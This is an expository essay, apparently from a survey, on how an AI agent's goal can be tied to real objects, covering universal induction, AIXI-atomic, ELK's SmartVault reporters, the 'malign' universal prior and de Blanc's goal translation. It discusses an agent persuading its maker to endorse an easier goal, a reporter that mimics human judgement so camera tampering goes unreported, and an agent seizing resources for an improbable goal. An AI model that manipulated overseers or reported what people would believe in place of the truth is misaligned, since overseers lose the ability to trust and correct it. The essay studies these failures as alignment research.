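Suppose the pool contains two functions with equal probability. Under one, only diamonds are worth anything, and under the other, any clear stone is worth as much as a diamond. In a day the agent can make 10 diamonds or 30 glass stones. Diamonds are worth 10 under both functions, while the glass is worth 0 or 30, or 15 on average. The agent could also spend a tenth of the day asking its maker, which would leave time for 9 diamonds or 27 glass stones. If she always answers truthfully, asking is worth

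0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 27 = 18

so the agent asks. If it scored futures with its present probabilities, it would ignore an answer of "diamonds only", because 27 glass stones would still count as 13.5 and 9 diamonds as 9.

Because the inner sum depends only on the history, Dewey's agent also has a utility function over histories. The rule for P(U | h) specifies its goal, and a bad rule gives the agent a reason to influence what it learns. Suppose the rule makes the goal whatever the maker says it is. She would say "diamonds only", but the agent could talk her into saying "any clear stone", which would raise its score from 9 to 27. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents that learn their values have this problem and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

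Another remedy is to treat the right utility function as a fact that the agent's actions can't change. An answer the agent gets through persuasion is then poor evidence, and the agent can't expect any question to raise the probability of the easier goal, because under Bayes' rule the expected later probability equals the present one. Arbital similarly says that the boundaries of a category like "diamond" should be a historical fact for the agent rather than something to be decided in its future.

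For a goal about the world, the members of the pool have to depend on the internal workings of programs. Each member would contain a different interpretation map, and the labelled pictures would be the evidence for one map over another.

### Which rule do the labels favour?

Assume that a map's prior weight falls by half with each bit of its length, and compare two maps, with invented lengths:

| Map | Length | What counts as a diamond |
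|---|---|---|
| Object | 250 bits | A stone of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others |
| Labeller | 300 bits | A stone that the labeller takes for a diamond |

The object map starts with a lead of 2⁵⁰. Suppose each map allows a 1% chance that any given label differs from its prediction. While the labeller makes no mistakes, the maps predict every label equally well and the lead stays the same. Then she labels a piece of glass "diamond". The object map gave that label a probability of 0.01 and the labeller map gave it 0.99, so the lead shrinks by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. Eight such mistakes are enough to reverse the lead.

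If the labeller makes one mistake in a thousand, this will take about 8,000 labels. Collecting more labels only makes things worse, because the convergence theorem for universal induction applies to labels as it does to any other data. The agent will come to predict her labels, including the mistakes.

If the labeller never makes a mistake, the labels will never distinguish the two maps, so the choice between them will always depend on their lengths. The lengths might favour the object map, as they do here, but they depend on the language the maps are written in.

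A third map might count a stone as a diamond whenever the image on the sensor chip looks like one. The maker can rule out this map by testing convincing replicas in a laboratory and labelling their pictures "not diamond". Each such trick rules out a rival map, but she can use only tricks that she can detect herself, so her labels will never conflict with her own considered opinion.

The agent could also explain the mistakes with a two-part map, where one part finds diamonds and the other describes how the labeller goes wrong. This map fits the labels as well as the labeller map does, and the maker would be happy for the agent to maximize what the first part finds. But other two-part maps fit just as well. In one, the first part counts glass replicas as diamonds, and the second describes the labeller as mistaken whenever she rejects a replica. Since they predict the same labels, the agent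 can again choose between the two maps only by length.

### Direct translators and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this choice for machine learning. Its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and says this problem is closely related to ontology identification.

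Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. A trained predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. Some of those actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow. They might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera, and the video would still look fine.

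Since the predictor correctly predicts the effects of the tampering, its internal state must contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second trained component that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can answer these questions reliably in simple cases, where a weak AI has operated the vault. They hope a reporter trained on those answers will also be correct in cases that nobody understands.

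To see how this could fail, they assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which, and probabilities for each variable given those it depends on. Two very different reporters would then do equally well in training:

- The direct translator calculates each variable in the human net from variables in the predictor's net. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the diamond among those points and reports whether they are inside the vault.
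- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

They disagree when a person would be fooled. As with the labels, any mistake in the training answers favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

Penalizing length may not favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The translator can be shorter, because it only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world. But the simulator's length is fixed, and the translator's grows with the distance between the human ontology and the predictor's. The translator may be short if the predictor represents solid objects, longer if it represents molecules, and longer again for atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit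 on its length, although they concede that the physical world can't supply endless layers. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* also concludes that a strong demand for simplicity may rule out the direct translator.

They also consider penalizing computing time. A direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while a human simulator has to reason through the human model from the beginning. This penalty fails if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer quickly, but they consider it more hopeful than the penalty on length.

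Another idea is to penalize reporters that wait for the finished video, since the translator should be able to answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is not yet settled. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe would therefore give a wrong answer before the translator could answer.

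Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, which a simulator of human opinion would otherwise ignore. A reporter could get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would think possible after seeing the video.

Christiano and colleagues propose one test that is particularly relevant to universal induction, which is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors. A translator works with only one predictor, or with very similar ones, because it relies on particular variables having particular meanings, while a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs video. A human simulator could get around the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers for all but one. This check adds little length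 if the predictor has a short description, and universal induction gives the most weight to short programs.

For the same reason, AIXI would need a different translator for nearly every surviving program, while one human simulator would serve them all.

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find a single plausible failure. They also see little reason to think the problem is insurmountable, and they don't know whether ontology identification is 50% of what remains to be solved or 5%. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* notes that people learn each other's concepts from a few examples and can often tell when someone else has understood. That is encouraging, but people start with similar brains and senses, while two programs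 that predict the same percepts may share nothing comparable.

### Finding the observer in the world

We can speak of what causes a percept only if the program contains a world in which causes operate. As Arbital notes, simulating a universe of atoms doesn't specify where the agent is or how the motion of atoms becomes its sense data. So a program that simulates a universe must also contain a locator, a rule that finds the agent's camera and turns what happens there into percepts.

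The locator can be long. The observable universe contains roughly 4 × 10⁸⁶ cubic centimetres, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds have passed since the Big Bang. Picking out one cubic centimetre takes log₂(4 × 10⁸⁶), or about 288 bits, and picking out one second takes about 58 more, so specifying where and when the camera starts recording takes roughly 350 bits. A place with some distinguishing feature, such as the exact centre of a simulated grid, can have a much shorter description.

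Marcus Hutter argued in 2010 that any proposed theory of everything should be judged by its own length plus the length of the locator. If only the theory's own length counted, the best theory would be one that contains everything. For example, a very short program can print the binary numbers one after another, and its output will eventually include any finite record of observations. But finding a typical record of a million bits in this output takes a locator of about a million bits, so the theory and locator together are no shorter than the record itself.

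The computer engineer Wei Dai used the same sum to weight observers. His proposal, UDASSA, gives an observer's experience the weight that the universal prior assigns to a description of it, which may consist of a world and a location. Two people with identical experiences can then receive very different weights. If it takes 350 bits to locate one and 50 to locate the other, the second gets 2³⁰⁰ times as much weight.

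The universal prior, however, depends only on the total length and does not mark where the world ends and the locator begins. This division can matter even for the blinking light. In one program, a lamp blinks and the locator always reads the same spot. In another, one lamp is always on, a second is always off, and the locator switches between them every second. Both programs output alternating 1s and 0s, starting with 1. If the maker labels the 1s "lit", the cause of the label in the first program is the state of the lamp. In the second, no lamp changes, and the readings differ only because the locator switches lamps. An agent that tried to produce more of this cause would have nothing in the world to act on.

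A program also doesn't determine how it should be divided into a world and a locator. If the entire program is called the world and the locator merely copies the output, the nearest cause of every picture is a row of symbols on a tape. If a bare counter is called the world and the locator does all the physics, the world contains no stone. A physicist would choose a more sensible division than either of these, but would recognize it by already knowing what stones and cameras are.

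### Universes whose inhabitants simulate the predictor

The number of bits needed to specify a location is also central to the claim that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that it gives a lot of weight to hypotheses under someone else's deliberate control. Paul Christiano made the argument in 2016, and Mark Xu wrote a longer version in 2020. The argument starts with the fact that some short programs simulate universes, and life might evolve in a few of these. Some of the inhabitants might become very capable, discover universal induction, and realise that agents in other universes may be using it to make important decisions.

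These inhabitants could try to influence such an agent by simulating its surroundings and writing its percepts, in order, at a place in their own universe that has a very short description. The program "simulate this universe and read what is written there" is then a hypothesis about the agent's percepts. It remains consistent with what the agent observes as long as the inhabitants copy the percepts correctly. When the agent faces a decision they care about, they can write something false.

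The weight of such a program depends on three unknown lengths. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis takes 500 bits for the laws of physics and 350 for the location of the camera, or 850 in total. The inhabitants' universe might take 400 bits and their chosen place 50. They must also divide their efforts among all the agents they would like to influence, in all universes. If this agent gets a share of 2⁻³⁰⁰, that adds 300 bits, so their hypothesis has an effective length of 750 bits and outweighs the ordinary one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. If the share is 2⁻⁴⁵⁰, the total is 900 bits and the ordinary hypothesis outweighs theirs by a factor of 2⁵⁰.

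The inhabitants have two advantages in this competition. They can pick a place with a short description, whereas the camera is wherever its owner put it. They can also ignore every universe and location without an agent worth influencing, while the ordinary hypothesis must include all the bits needed to single out one camera among all possible places.

It is reasonable to doubt that any civilization would try to influence the agent. Its inhabitants would need enormous computing power, an interest in universes they can never visit, and an expectation that someone there is using universal induction, which no real computer can run. Different civilizations might also push the agent in opposite directions. These doubts reduce the weight, but perhaps not by enough. If only a millionth of the hypothetical civilizations' weight belongs to those that would try, the reduction is about 20 bits, and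 a lead of 2¹⁰⁰ falls to 2⁸⁰.

A maker could change the prior instead. The inhabitants' program has to run a whole universe until a civilization arises, and then run that civilization's simulation of the agent. The universal prior ignores running time, so this extra computation doesn't lower the program's weight. A prior that penalized slow programs would lower it, but would also penalize ordinary simulations of physics, which may be very slow too. She could also choose a reference machine with the known laws of physics built in. That would shorten the ordinary hypothesis without obviously shortening the inhabitants', but only to the extent that she already knows the right physics.

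The best-known reply appeals to the convergence bound. A hypothesis that confidently predicts something false loses its weight, so the inhabitants can't mislead the agent forever. If the ordinary hypothesis is true, deterministic and 850 bits long, dominance implies that the mixture can give the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 850 times. The bound limits the number of these errors but not when they occur, so it is reassuring for an agent that makes millions of small decisions but less so for one that might make a single irreversible decision.

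A goal defined by the causes of percepts is vulnerable even if nobody falsifies a percept. Arbital describes a related danger called "Christiano's hack". Distant superintelligences could predictably decide to simulate many agents that cannot distinguish themselves from the real one, and so choose the most probable cause of the real agent's sense data. The agent would then try to produce more of whatever the simulators had used to cause its pictures of diamonds. Its predictions could all be correct, in which case no later percept would reduce the weight of the programs that contain the simulators.

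## What happens if every hypothesis must use a vocabulary we chose?

A designer who can't read the programs that universal induction favours could restrict the agent to hypotheses she can read. Every hypothesis would describe the world in the same terms, so one utility function would work for all of them. A thought experiment shows how this can fail. Suppose an agent meant to make diamonds can consider only hypotheses about classical atoms. If the world turns out to consist of something else, the agent can still explain its observations as the output of a computer made of atoms, and it will then try to make diamonds outside what it takes to be a simulation.

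### An agent that believes only in atoms

Arbital describes an agent called AIXI-atomic. Its maker knows the physics of about 1900, which includes atoms but not nuclei. She requires every hypothesis to describe a world made of atoms, with a number for each atom's element and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is number 6, so an atom in a diamond appears as a 6 followed by a list of exactly four other 6s. The utility function counts these entries.

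Such worlds don't fit some familiar observations. For instance, classical physics implies that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, an error known as the ultraviolet catastrophe. The thought experiment therefore allows ad hoc rules that reproduce everything the maker has observed so far. It also avoids the need to locate the agent, because each world contains exactly one computer powerful enough to run it. A fixed rule turns the light that reaches the computer's webcam into percepts.

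The rest works as in AIXI, except that the agent maximizes the expected amount of diamond, instead of reward, up to some future date. The maker doesn't have to write a separate interpretation map for each hypothesis, because a 6 means carbon in all of them.

Suppose this agent runs in a universe exactly like ours except for the one extra computer. At first its best hypothesis is an ordinary classical world, whose atoms correspond fairly well to real ones. Then experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, which none of its hypotheses describes directly. But atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. According to Arbital, the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits the experiments would probably be an enormous computer made of atoms, which simulates a quantum universe and controls what the agent's webcam receives.

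Suppose the ordinary classical world takes 400 bits to describe, while the simulator takes 700, with 200 for the computer and 500 for the quantum laws. The classical world then starts out 2³⁰⁰ times more probable. If each experimental reading favours the simulator by a factor of two, the two hypotheses are equally probable after 300 readings, and the simulator is more probable after that.

If all programs were allowed, such a simulator would have only a tiny share of the weight. But AIXI-atomic's maker has excluded the shorter program that it simulates, so the simulator has the largest share. The agent still predicts almost as well, because using a simulated computer adds only about 200 bits to the limit on its total loss. A maker who judged the agent by its predictions would not notice the problem.

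### Diamonds outside the simulation

Under the simulator hypothesis, the stones in the maker's laboratory are patterns in a computer's memory, so the utility function does not count them. It counts the carbon atoms in the outer world, including any in the computer.

According to Arbital, it is not obvious how the agent would then behave. The computer might store each 1 as a carbon atom bonded to four others and each 0 as a carbon atom with a broken bond. The agent would then do whatever in our universe it expected to fill the memory with 1s. If the computer contained no carbon and nothing in the outer world responded to the simulation, the agent's actions would make no difference under this hypothesis, so a less likely hypothesis would determine its choice.

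An agent with so little influence over its goal may still be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong rated the danger as low in *AI ontology crises: an informal typology*, a LessWrong post from October 2011, because he thought an agent that could no longer affect its utility would most likely do nothing. One commenter replied that the agent would probably act for the sake of unlikely worlds in which it did have some influence, or gather resources to find out whether it had any. Another described an agent that cares only about moving a speck of dust by one micrometre on a distant planet, and only if the planet meets a condition that is almost certainly false. The commenter argued that this agent would still take over the universe, in case the speck was there.

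Armstrong answered that he had meant agents for which influence was impossible, not just very difficult. But this exception is unlikely to apply to AIXI-atomic, because it gives some weight to a vast range of atomic worlds that fit its percepts, including some in which its actions affect the amount of carbon.

### Ruling out a world and being indifferent to it

The maker might decide that the restricted prior is the problem and allow quantum worlds again. Her utility function can't detect any 6s in those worlds, so it assigns them all the same value. As the case of the missing lamp suggested, adding them doesn't change the agent's choices.

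Suppose that 99.99% of the posterior weight is on quantum worlds, where utility is c whatever the agent does. The other 0.01% is on atomic worlds, where one act yields u units of diamond and another yields 1,000 more. Their expected utilities are

first act: 0.9999 × c + 0.0001 × (u + 1000)

second act: 0.9999 × c + 0.0001 × u

The first act is better by 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, whether c is zero or a million. If the agent had ruled out quantum worlds from the start, all its weight would be on atomic worlds, and it would still choose the first act, but by a margin of 1,000.

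The general result takes one more step. Let p be the prior weight of the worlds that the utility function can read, and let every other world have a utility that no policy can change. These worlds then add the same amount to the value of every policy, so for any two policies π and π′

V(π) − V(π′) = p × (R(π) − R(π′))

where R is the expected utility in the readable worlds alone, with their weights rescaled to add up to one. An agent that gives the other worlds zero prior weight simply maximizes R. Since p is positive, both agents rank all policies in the same order. The unreadable worlds can even have different constants, as long as no action affects them. The result also covers plans that involve learning, because a policy already specifies a response to every possible percept.

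One of the two agents can be almost certain that it lives in a quantum world while the other is certain that it doesn't, yet they act identically until they receive a percept that is impossible in every readable world. The first agent is then indifferent between all actions, and the second has no hypotheses left.

A small difference in the quantum worlds would be enough to change the decision. If the utility function could detect that the second act produced 0.2 more units of diamond there, that would add 0.9999 × 0.2, or about 0.2, to the act's expected utility, which outweighs the first act's advantage of 0.1. The strange atomic worlds would still be on the list, but they would rarely matter. However, the maker would need a utility function that can find diamonds in a quantum world, and the fixed vocabulary was supposed to spare her that work.

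Arbital compares AIXI-atomic's error about carbon to that of a person who learns that everything consists of atoms and despairs because there seems to be no room for love, free will, or even people. On this account, human desires evolved to respond to built-in ways of representing other people. A description in terms of atoms doesn't trigger these desires, so the person concludes that a world of atoms contains nothing of value.

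### A goal that never changes

A commenter on Armstrong's typology concluded that an agent whose prior and utility function share an ontology can never abandon that ontology. Either its observations confuse it more and more or, if the prior is expressive enough, it models them in the original terms. In both cases the utility function still applies unchanged, but it may no longer correspond to reality in the way its designers intended.

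Suppose the confused agent watches the blinking light with only two hypotheses, that the lamp is always on and that it is always off. It gives them equal prior weights and assumes that the sensor misreads the lamp 10% of the time. The readings are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After each 1, the agent is 90% confident that the lamp is on, so it predicts another 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The next reading is always 0, but the agent never learns the pattern. If its goal is for the lamp to be lit, the goal is still well defined throughout, and its expected value alternates between 0.9 and 0.5.

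De Blanc says that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. This is true of the lamp agent but not of AIXI-atomic, which can predict anything that a computer made of atoms can calculate. AIXI-atomic may be more dangerous than the agents he worries about, which move to a new ontology and must redefine their goals in it before they can plan. AIXI-atomic's goal never becomes undefined, so it has no reason to stop, ask for help or report a problem.

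Someone building the system today could avoid this particular failure by basing the vocabulary on quantum physics. Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet discover something more fundamental. It recommends designs that don't depend on knowing the fundamental physics or, failing that, a prominent warning that the design assumes we know it.

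### Hypothesis languages that a maker can read

Hypotheses can be restricted without committing the agent to a theory of physics. Arbital proposes "transparent priors", which limit the hypotheses to a language that the utility function can interpret. The language should still be Turing-complete (able to express any computation), so that the agent can explain any computable sequence of percepts. The three-variable world in *Model-based Utility Functions* was transparent in this sense, but far from Turing-complete.

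Arbital's example, which it calls unrealistic, is the dynamic Bayesian network. This is a Bayes net that repeats at every time step, with arrows from the variables at one step to those at the next. The entry asserts without proof that these networks can represent any Turing machine with limited memory. A short proof uses one variable for each cell of the tape, which records the cell's symbol and, if the machine's head is there, which rule the machine is following. Each cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours, so three arrows into each cell are enough. With no limit on the number of cells, the networks are Turing-complete.

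The benefit is that "the cause of this picture" has a meaning in every hypothesis. The maker can follow the arrows back from the picture in a network, whereas in an arbitrary program she has to decide for herself what counts as a cause. But the variables still have no names, so she may find the cause without knowing whether it is a diamond.

For this reason Arbital describes a richer language, in which objects have causal relations and are grouped into categories by similarity. The hope is that the simplest accurate hypothesis in this language would already contain a category for diamonds, perhaps number 803,844 on a long list. The maker could look for it by its structure, searching for things made of six parts of each of three kinds, with each thing bonded to four others like itself in a tetrahedral arrangement. The agent could then repeat the search itself whenever its model changed.

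Arbital suggests starting with an agent that learns a simple network by itself and has a goal about the cause of a cause of its percepts. Later versions would face evidence that changes the model, and then environments with several equally good descriptions. The most advanced agents would have to act while their hypotheses differ about what the goal refers to. An agent that uses universal induction always has to do this.

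### When the simulator is shorter

The proof that networks are general also shows how they can become unreadable. A network whose variables are the cells of a tape is formally a causal model, but its arrows describe how a computer works, not what it simulates. Arbital warns that the approach might fail if a network has no natural way to represent the environment except by simulating some other program.

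The lengths of the hypotheses determine when this happens. Let d be the length, in the chosen language, of the shortest direct description of the world, one whose terms refer to what the maker thinks they do. Let k be the length of the shortest ordinary program that makes the same predictions, and let b be the number of bits it takes to describe a computer in the chosen language. A simulator then takes about k + b bits, so it outweighs the direct description if

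k + b < d

Here b is the length of the interpreter in the invariance theorem, built out of causal variables. If k = 500 and b = 200, the simulator takes k + b = 700 bits. A direct description of 650 bits would have 2⁵⁰ times the simulator's weight, while one of 900 bits would have 2²⁰⁰ times less. In AIXI-atomic, a quantum world has no direct description, so none can outweigh the simulator.

Evidence can also come to favor the simulator, because a readable description is often only an approximation. Suppose the 650-bit description predicts each reading worse than the simulator does, by an average of 0.001 bits. Its 50-bit advantage will disappear after 50,000 readings.

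A maker could choose a language in which computers take more bits to describe. If b were raised to 10,000, any direct description under 10,500 bits would be shorter than the simulator. But if the world had no direct description that short, the agent might make many more errors before it learned to predict well. b is always finite in a Turing-complete language, so the simulator will still be shorter if the world is hard enough to describe directly. The maker also cannot ban computers from the agent's hypotheses, because the real world contains computers and the agent has to predict what they do.

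### The objection that hand-written vocabularies are a dead end

The commenter who called the diamond problem an artifact has a more basic objection, that writing down a model of the world and defining a diamond in it seems an obvious dead end for any realistic goal, and almost as obviously one for diamonds. If so, the failure of AIXI-atomic is no surprise and does not show that the problem is worth studying. The commenter adds that everyone they had talked to at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, fell back on a subtler justification when pressed. As far as the commenter knew, nobody had set out that justification in public.

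Arbital agrees that nobody should write a utility function by hand in this way, but replies that people who can't specify a goal as simple as making diamonds probably can't specify a more complicated one. The simple example also helps isolate the cause of the failure. AIXI-atomic has enormous computing power, a known link to its sensors, a precise goal and a vocabulary its maker can read, so it can't have failed for lack of any of these.

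The commenter prefers definitions that the agent learns from its percepts. Suppose the maker teaches AIXI-atomic what diamonds are with labelled pictures instead of the number 6. Before the quantum experiments, the agent would connect the label to carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Afterwards, the cause of the pictures could be a simulated stone or the memory cells that store it. The simulated stone is the right answer, and a good learner might find it. But the agent's goal would then count simulated diamonds, and running a chemist's simulation of diamonds might satisfy that goal with fewer resources than making real ones. To prevent this, the maker would have to specify which simulations count. So the objection is a good reason not to define diamonds by hand, but a learned definition still has to account for the simulator.

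### Models with several levels

People rarely describe the world in a single vocabulary. Engineers think about wings when they design an aeroplane, atoms when they do chemistry, and nuclei when they build a reactor. According to Arbital, any agent with limited computing power will probably use a similar multi-level model. It will know that a wing consists of atoms but seldom represent them. If the agent's goal refers to diamonds at an upper level, new physics at the lowest level need not affect the goal. But Arbital also predicts that agents will change how they represent diamonds, just to save computing time, long before they discover new physics, so their goals would need to survive such changes early on.

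The entry suggests starting with two levels and mentions half adders, which are circuits that add two bits, as a possible example. Suppose an agent wants a half adder to output 2 and believes the circuit contains two kinds of logic gate. It opens the case and finds five gates, all of the same kind. The lower level of its model changes completely, but at the upper level 1 and 1 still make 2, so the agent still knows how to get the output it wants.

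According to Arbital, there was no known proposal for reasoning with probabilities across several levels, even with unlimited computing power. A solution would have to leave most of the lower level blank until the agent needed it. It would also need a prior over multi-level models that evidence could revise, because a single hand-built model would be another fixed vocabulary.

The link between the levels can also give wrong answers in unusual cases. If an input voltage is halfway between the values for 0 and 1, the gates are in a definite physical state that may not correspond to any number at the upper level. A rule that mistakenly counted some of these states as 2 would do little harm in ordinary use, but an agent looking for the easiest way to get a 2 might find them.

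Multi-level models have one advantage over an interpretation map that a maker adds from outside, because the agent's percepts can correct a wrong link between levels, at least where the error affects something the agent observes. For example, an agent that uses the concept of a diamond to predict which stones will scratch glass will make mistakes if it has linked the concept to the wrong arrangement of atoms.

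But this advantage depends on the agent needing the upper level, and AIXI doesn't need it because it has enough computing power to work out everything from the lowest level. Adding a description of wings to a program that already simulates every atom makes the program longer without improving its predictions, so the universal prior gives the longer version less weight. A maker who wanted AIXI's hypotheses to have an upper level would have to build that requirement into the prior.

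## Can a goal be translated when one model replaces another?

A goal needs translation when the agent or its maker replaces the set of models, but not when evidence only shifts weight between programs that the utility function already covers. Peter de Blanc proposed translating goals automatically by matching each state of the new model to the states of the old one that behave most like it. In his small example, the method carries one goal over perfectly but would change another in a way that the person who set it might not have wanted. Some later writers doubt that the two models alone can determine the right translation.

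### Reweighting and replacement

Suppose an agent wants a warm room and its utility function covers both the fluid and molecular theories of heat. Lighting the stove is worth 10 under the fluid theory and 8 under the molecular theory. While the fluid theory has 90% of the weight, lighting the stove has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. Experiments then reduce the fluid theory's weight to 10%, and the expected utility becomes 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. The expected utility has changed because the agent's beliefs have, but its utility function is the same. AIXI's list of programs never changes, so the only kind of ontology shift it can go through is a change in their weights.

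An agent with less computing power can't start with the whole list of models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that Bayesian updating works by ruling models out, so the agent has to be large enough at the start to model many ways the world might be. An agent that is small compared with the world may have to adopt a model it never had before, and its utility function won't apply to that model's states. An agent's maker can also replace its models deliberately, for instance by replacing AIXI-atomic's atomic hypotheses with quantum ones.

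A programmer could also translate the goal before turning the agent on. De Blanc expects that she would specify a utility function for one model she understands, and that a procedure would extend it to all the others. Every later ontology shift would then only change how much weight the agent gives each model. For universal induction, such a procedure would supply the missing utilities for programs' internal states, but it would have to translate the goal from the programmer's model to any possible program. De Blanc starts with the simpler case of one old model and one new one.

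### Matching states by their behaviour

His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probabilities of the sensor readings. Both models use the same actions and readings.

The translation relies on a map φ, which gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

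U′(new state j) = the sum over all old states i of φ(i | j) × U(i)

If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state's utility is 0.7.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match them perfectly, and if their structures are nearly identical, it should match them nearly perfectly. He reasons that two models of the same reality should both resemble it, and therefore each other.

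He adds a second map, φ⁻¹, which takes old states to new ones but may not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating the current state into the old model, predicting an action's result there, and translating that result back should give an answer close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should also agree between the models.

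De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another name for the relative entropy used in the proof of the convergence theorem:

D(P ‖ Q) = the sum over all outcomes i of P(i) × log₂(P(i) ÷ Q(i))

Here P is the true distribution and Q is the approximation. The divergence is zero if they are equal. If P assigns probability 1 to an outcome and Q assigns it 1/4, the divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If Q assigns zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under P, the divergence is infinite.

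Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of transition probabilities for action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be their tables of sensor probabilities. The best maps minimize

the sum over all x of [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where one reads each product from right to left, and D adds up the divergences for all starting states. (The formula printed in the paper also translates the sensor readings as if they were states, which can't be right. This version follows the paper's prose.)

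In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which isn't symmetrical. The total is symmetrical, however, because swapping the two models along with the two maps leaves it unchanged. The infinite penalty is also useful because it prevents a translation from ruling out anything that can happen.

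### A corridor with a fifth square

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

His program searched for the maps by hill climbing, which means starting from random values and repeatedly making small changes that lower the total. The best φ from ten runs was:

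| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so old square 4 has utility 1 and the others have 0. In the bottom row, the translated utilities are 1 for the new fifth square and 0 for the rest. The translation preserves the goal exactly, partly because a sensor detects the right end in both models.

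If the goal had been to stand on the third square, the translated utilities would be those in the row for old square 3. The new fourth square would have utility 1 and the new third square only 0.496, so the agent would go to the fourth. The old third square was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the longer corridor these are different squares, and the one next to the right end gets the higher utility. A goal of standing on the second square would still send the agent to the second square from the left. In both cases, the target square keeps its distance from the nearer end. If the maker had meant the third square from a door on the left, the agent would end up one square too far to the right.

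The figure 0.496 means that the new middle square behaves about as much like old square 3 as like old square 2. The agent would treat this figure as the middle square's value, although it doesn't measure how good the square is. The agent would therefore leave the middle square for any gamble with a better than 49.6% chance of reaching the fourth square, even if losing left it somewhere worthless.

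Neither corridor can simulate the other perfectly. In the new model, moving right from square 2 always leads to square 3. Simulating this in the old model means translating new square 2 into old square 2 and moving right to old square 3. But φ⁻¹ translates old square 3 back into new square 4 with probability 0.715 and into new square 3 with probability 0.283. The error for this move is therefore log₂(1/0.283), or about 1.8 bits. If φ⁻¹ always translated old square 3 into new square 4, the error would be infinite.

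De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends and roughly true of the old inner squares, which come back as themselves about 85% of the time. But the new middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result.

### What matching by behaviour can miss

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is defined only for a certain class of models and is impractical for large ones. A program with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ states, and φ needs a column for each. His search also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. If these maps translate a goal differently, the agent's new goal could depend on where the search began. He leaves continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and changes to the agent's sensors to future work.

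Even a perfect search would have trouble with the blinking light, which comes from a lamp in program A and from a screen in program C. If each program has only two states, on and off, they have the same structure and produce the same readings, so they match perfectly. The goal of having the lamp lit in A would become the goal of having the screen lit in C. The match would fail if the agent could walk behind the screen, because its model of the screen would then be more detailed.

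The method handles the sealed box that the agent launches into space better than the canonical model does, because de Blanc's criterion also depends on how a state comes about. If the agent saw a diamond go into the box, a map that swapped diamond and glass would make the two models disagree about the result of closing the lid. But if an unseen coin toss determined the contents, the swap would cause no such disagreement, and the method might translate a goal about diamonds into a goal about glass.

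The map also can't indicate that nothing in the new model corresponds to the goal, because the probabilities in each column must add up to one. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* gives the example of someone who has the goal of finding his sister and then learns that he doesn't have one. De Blanc's map would still match every state of the new model to some state in which the sister exists.

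Colthurst (2013) raises a different objection, that composing the old utility function with a map can lose detail. Suppose a robot wants to reach the far end of a line. It believes the line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and assigns each a utility equal to its number. It then finds that the line has a hundred positions, ten for each old one. Positions 40 to 49 all correspond to old position 4, so the robot gains no utility by moving from 40 to 49, though it would presumably prefer its utility to rise at every step.

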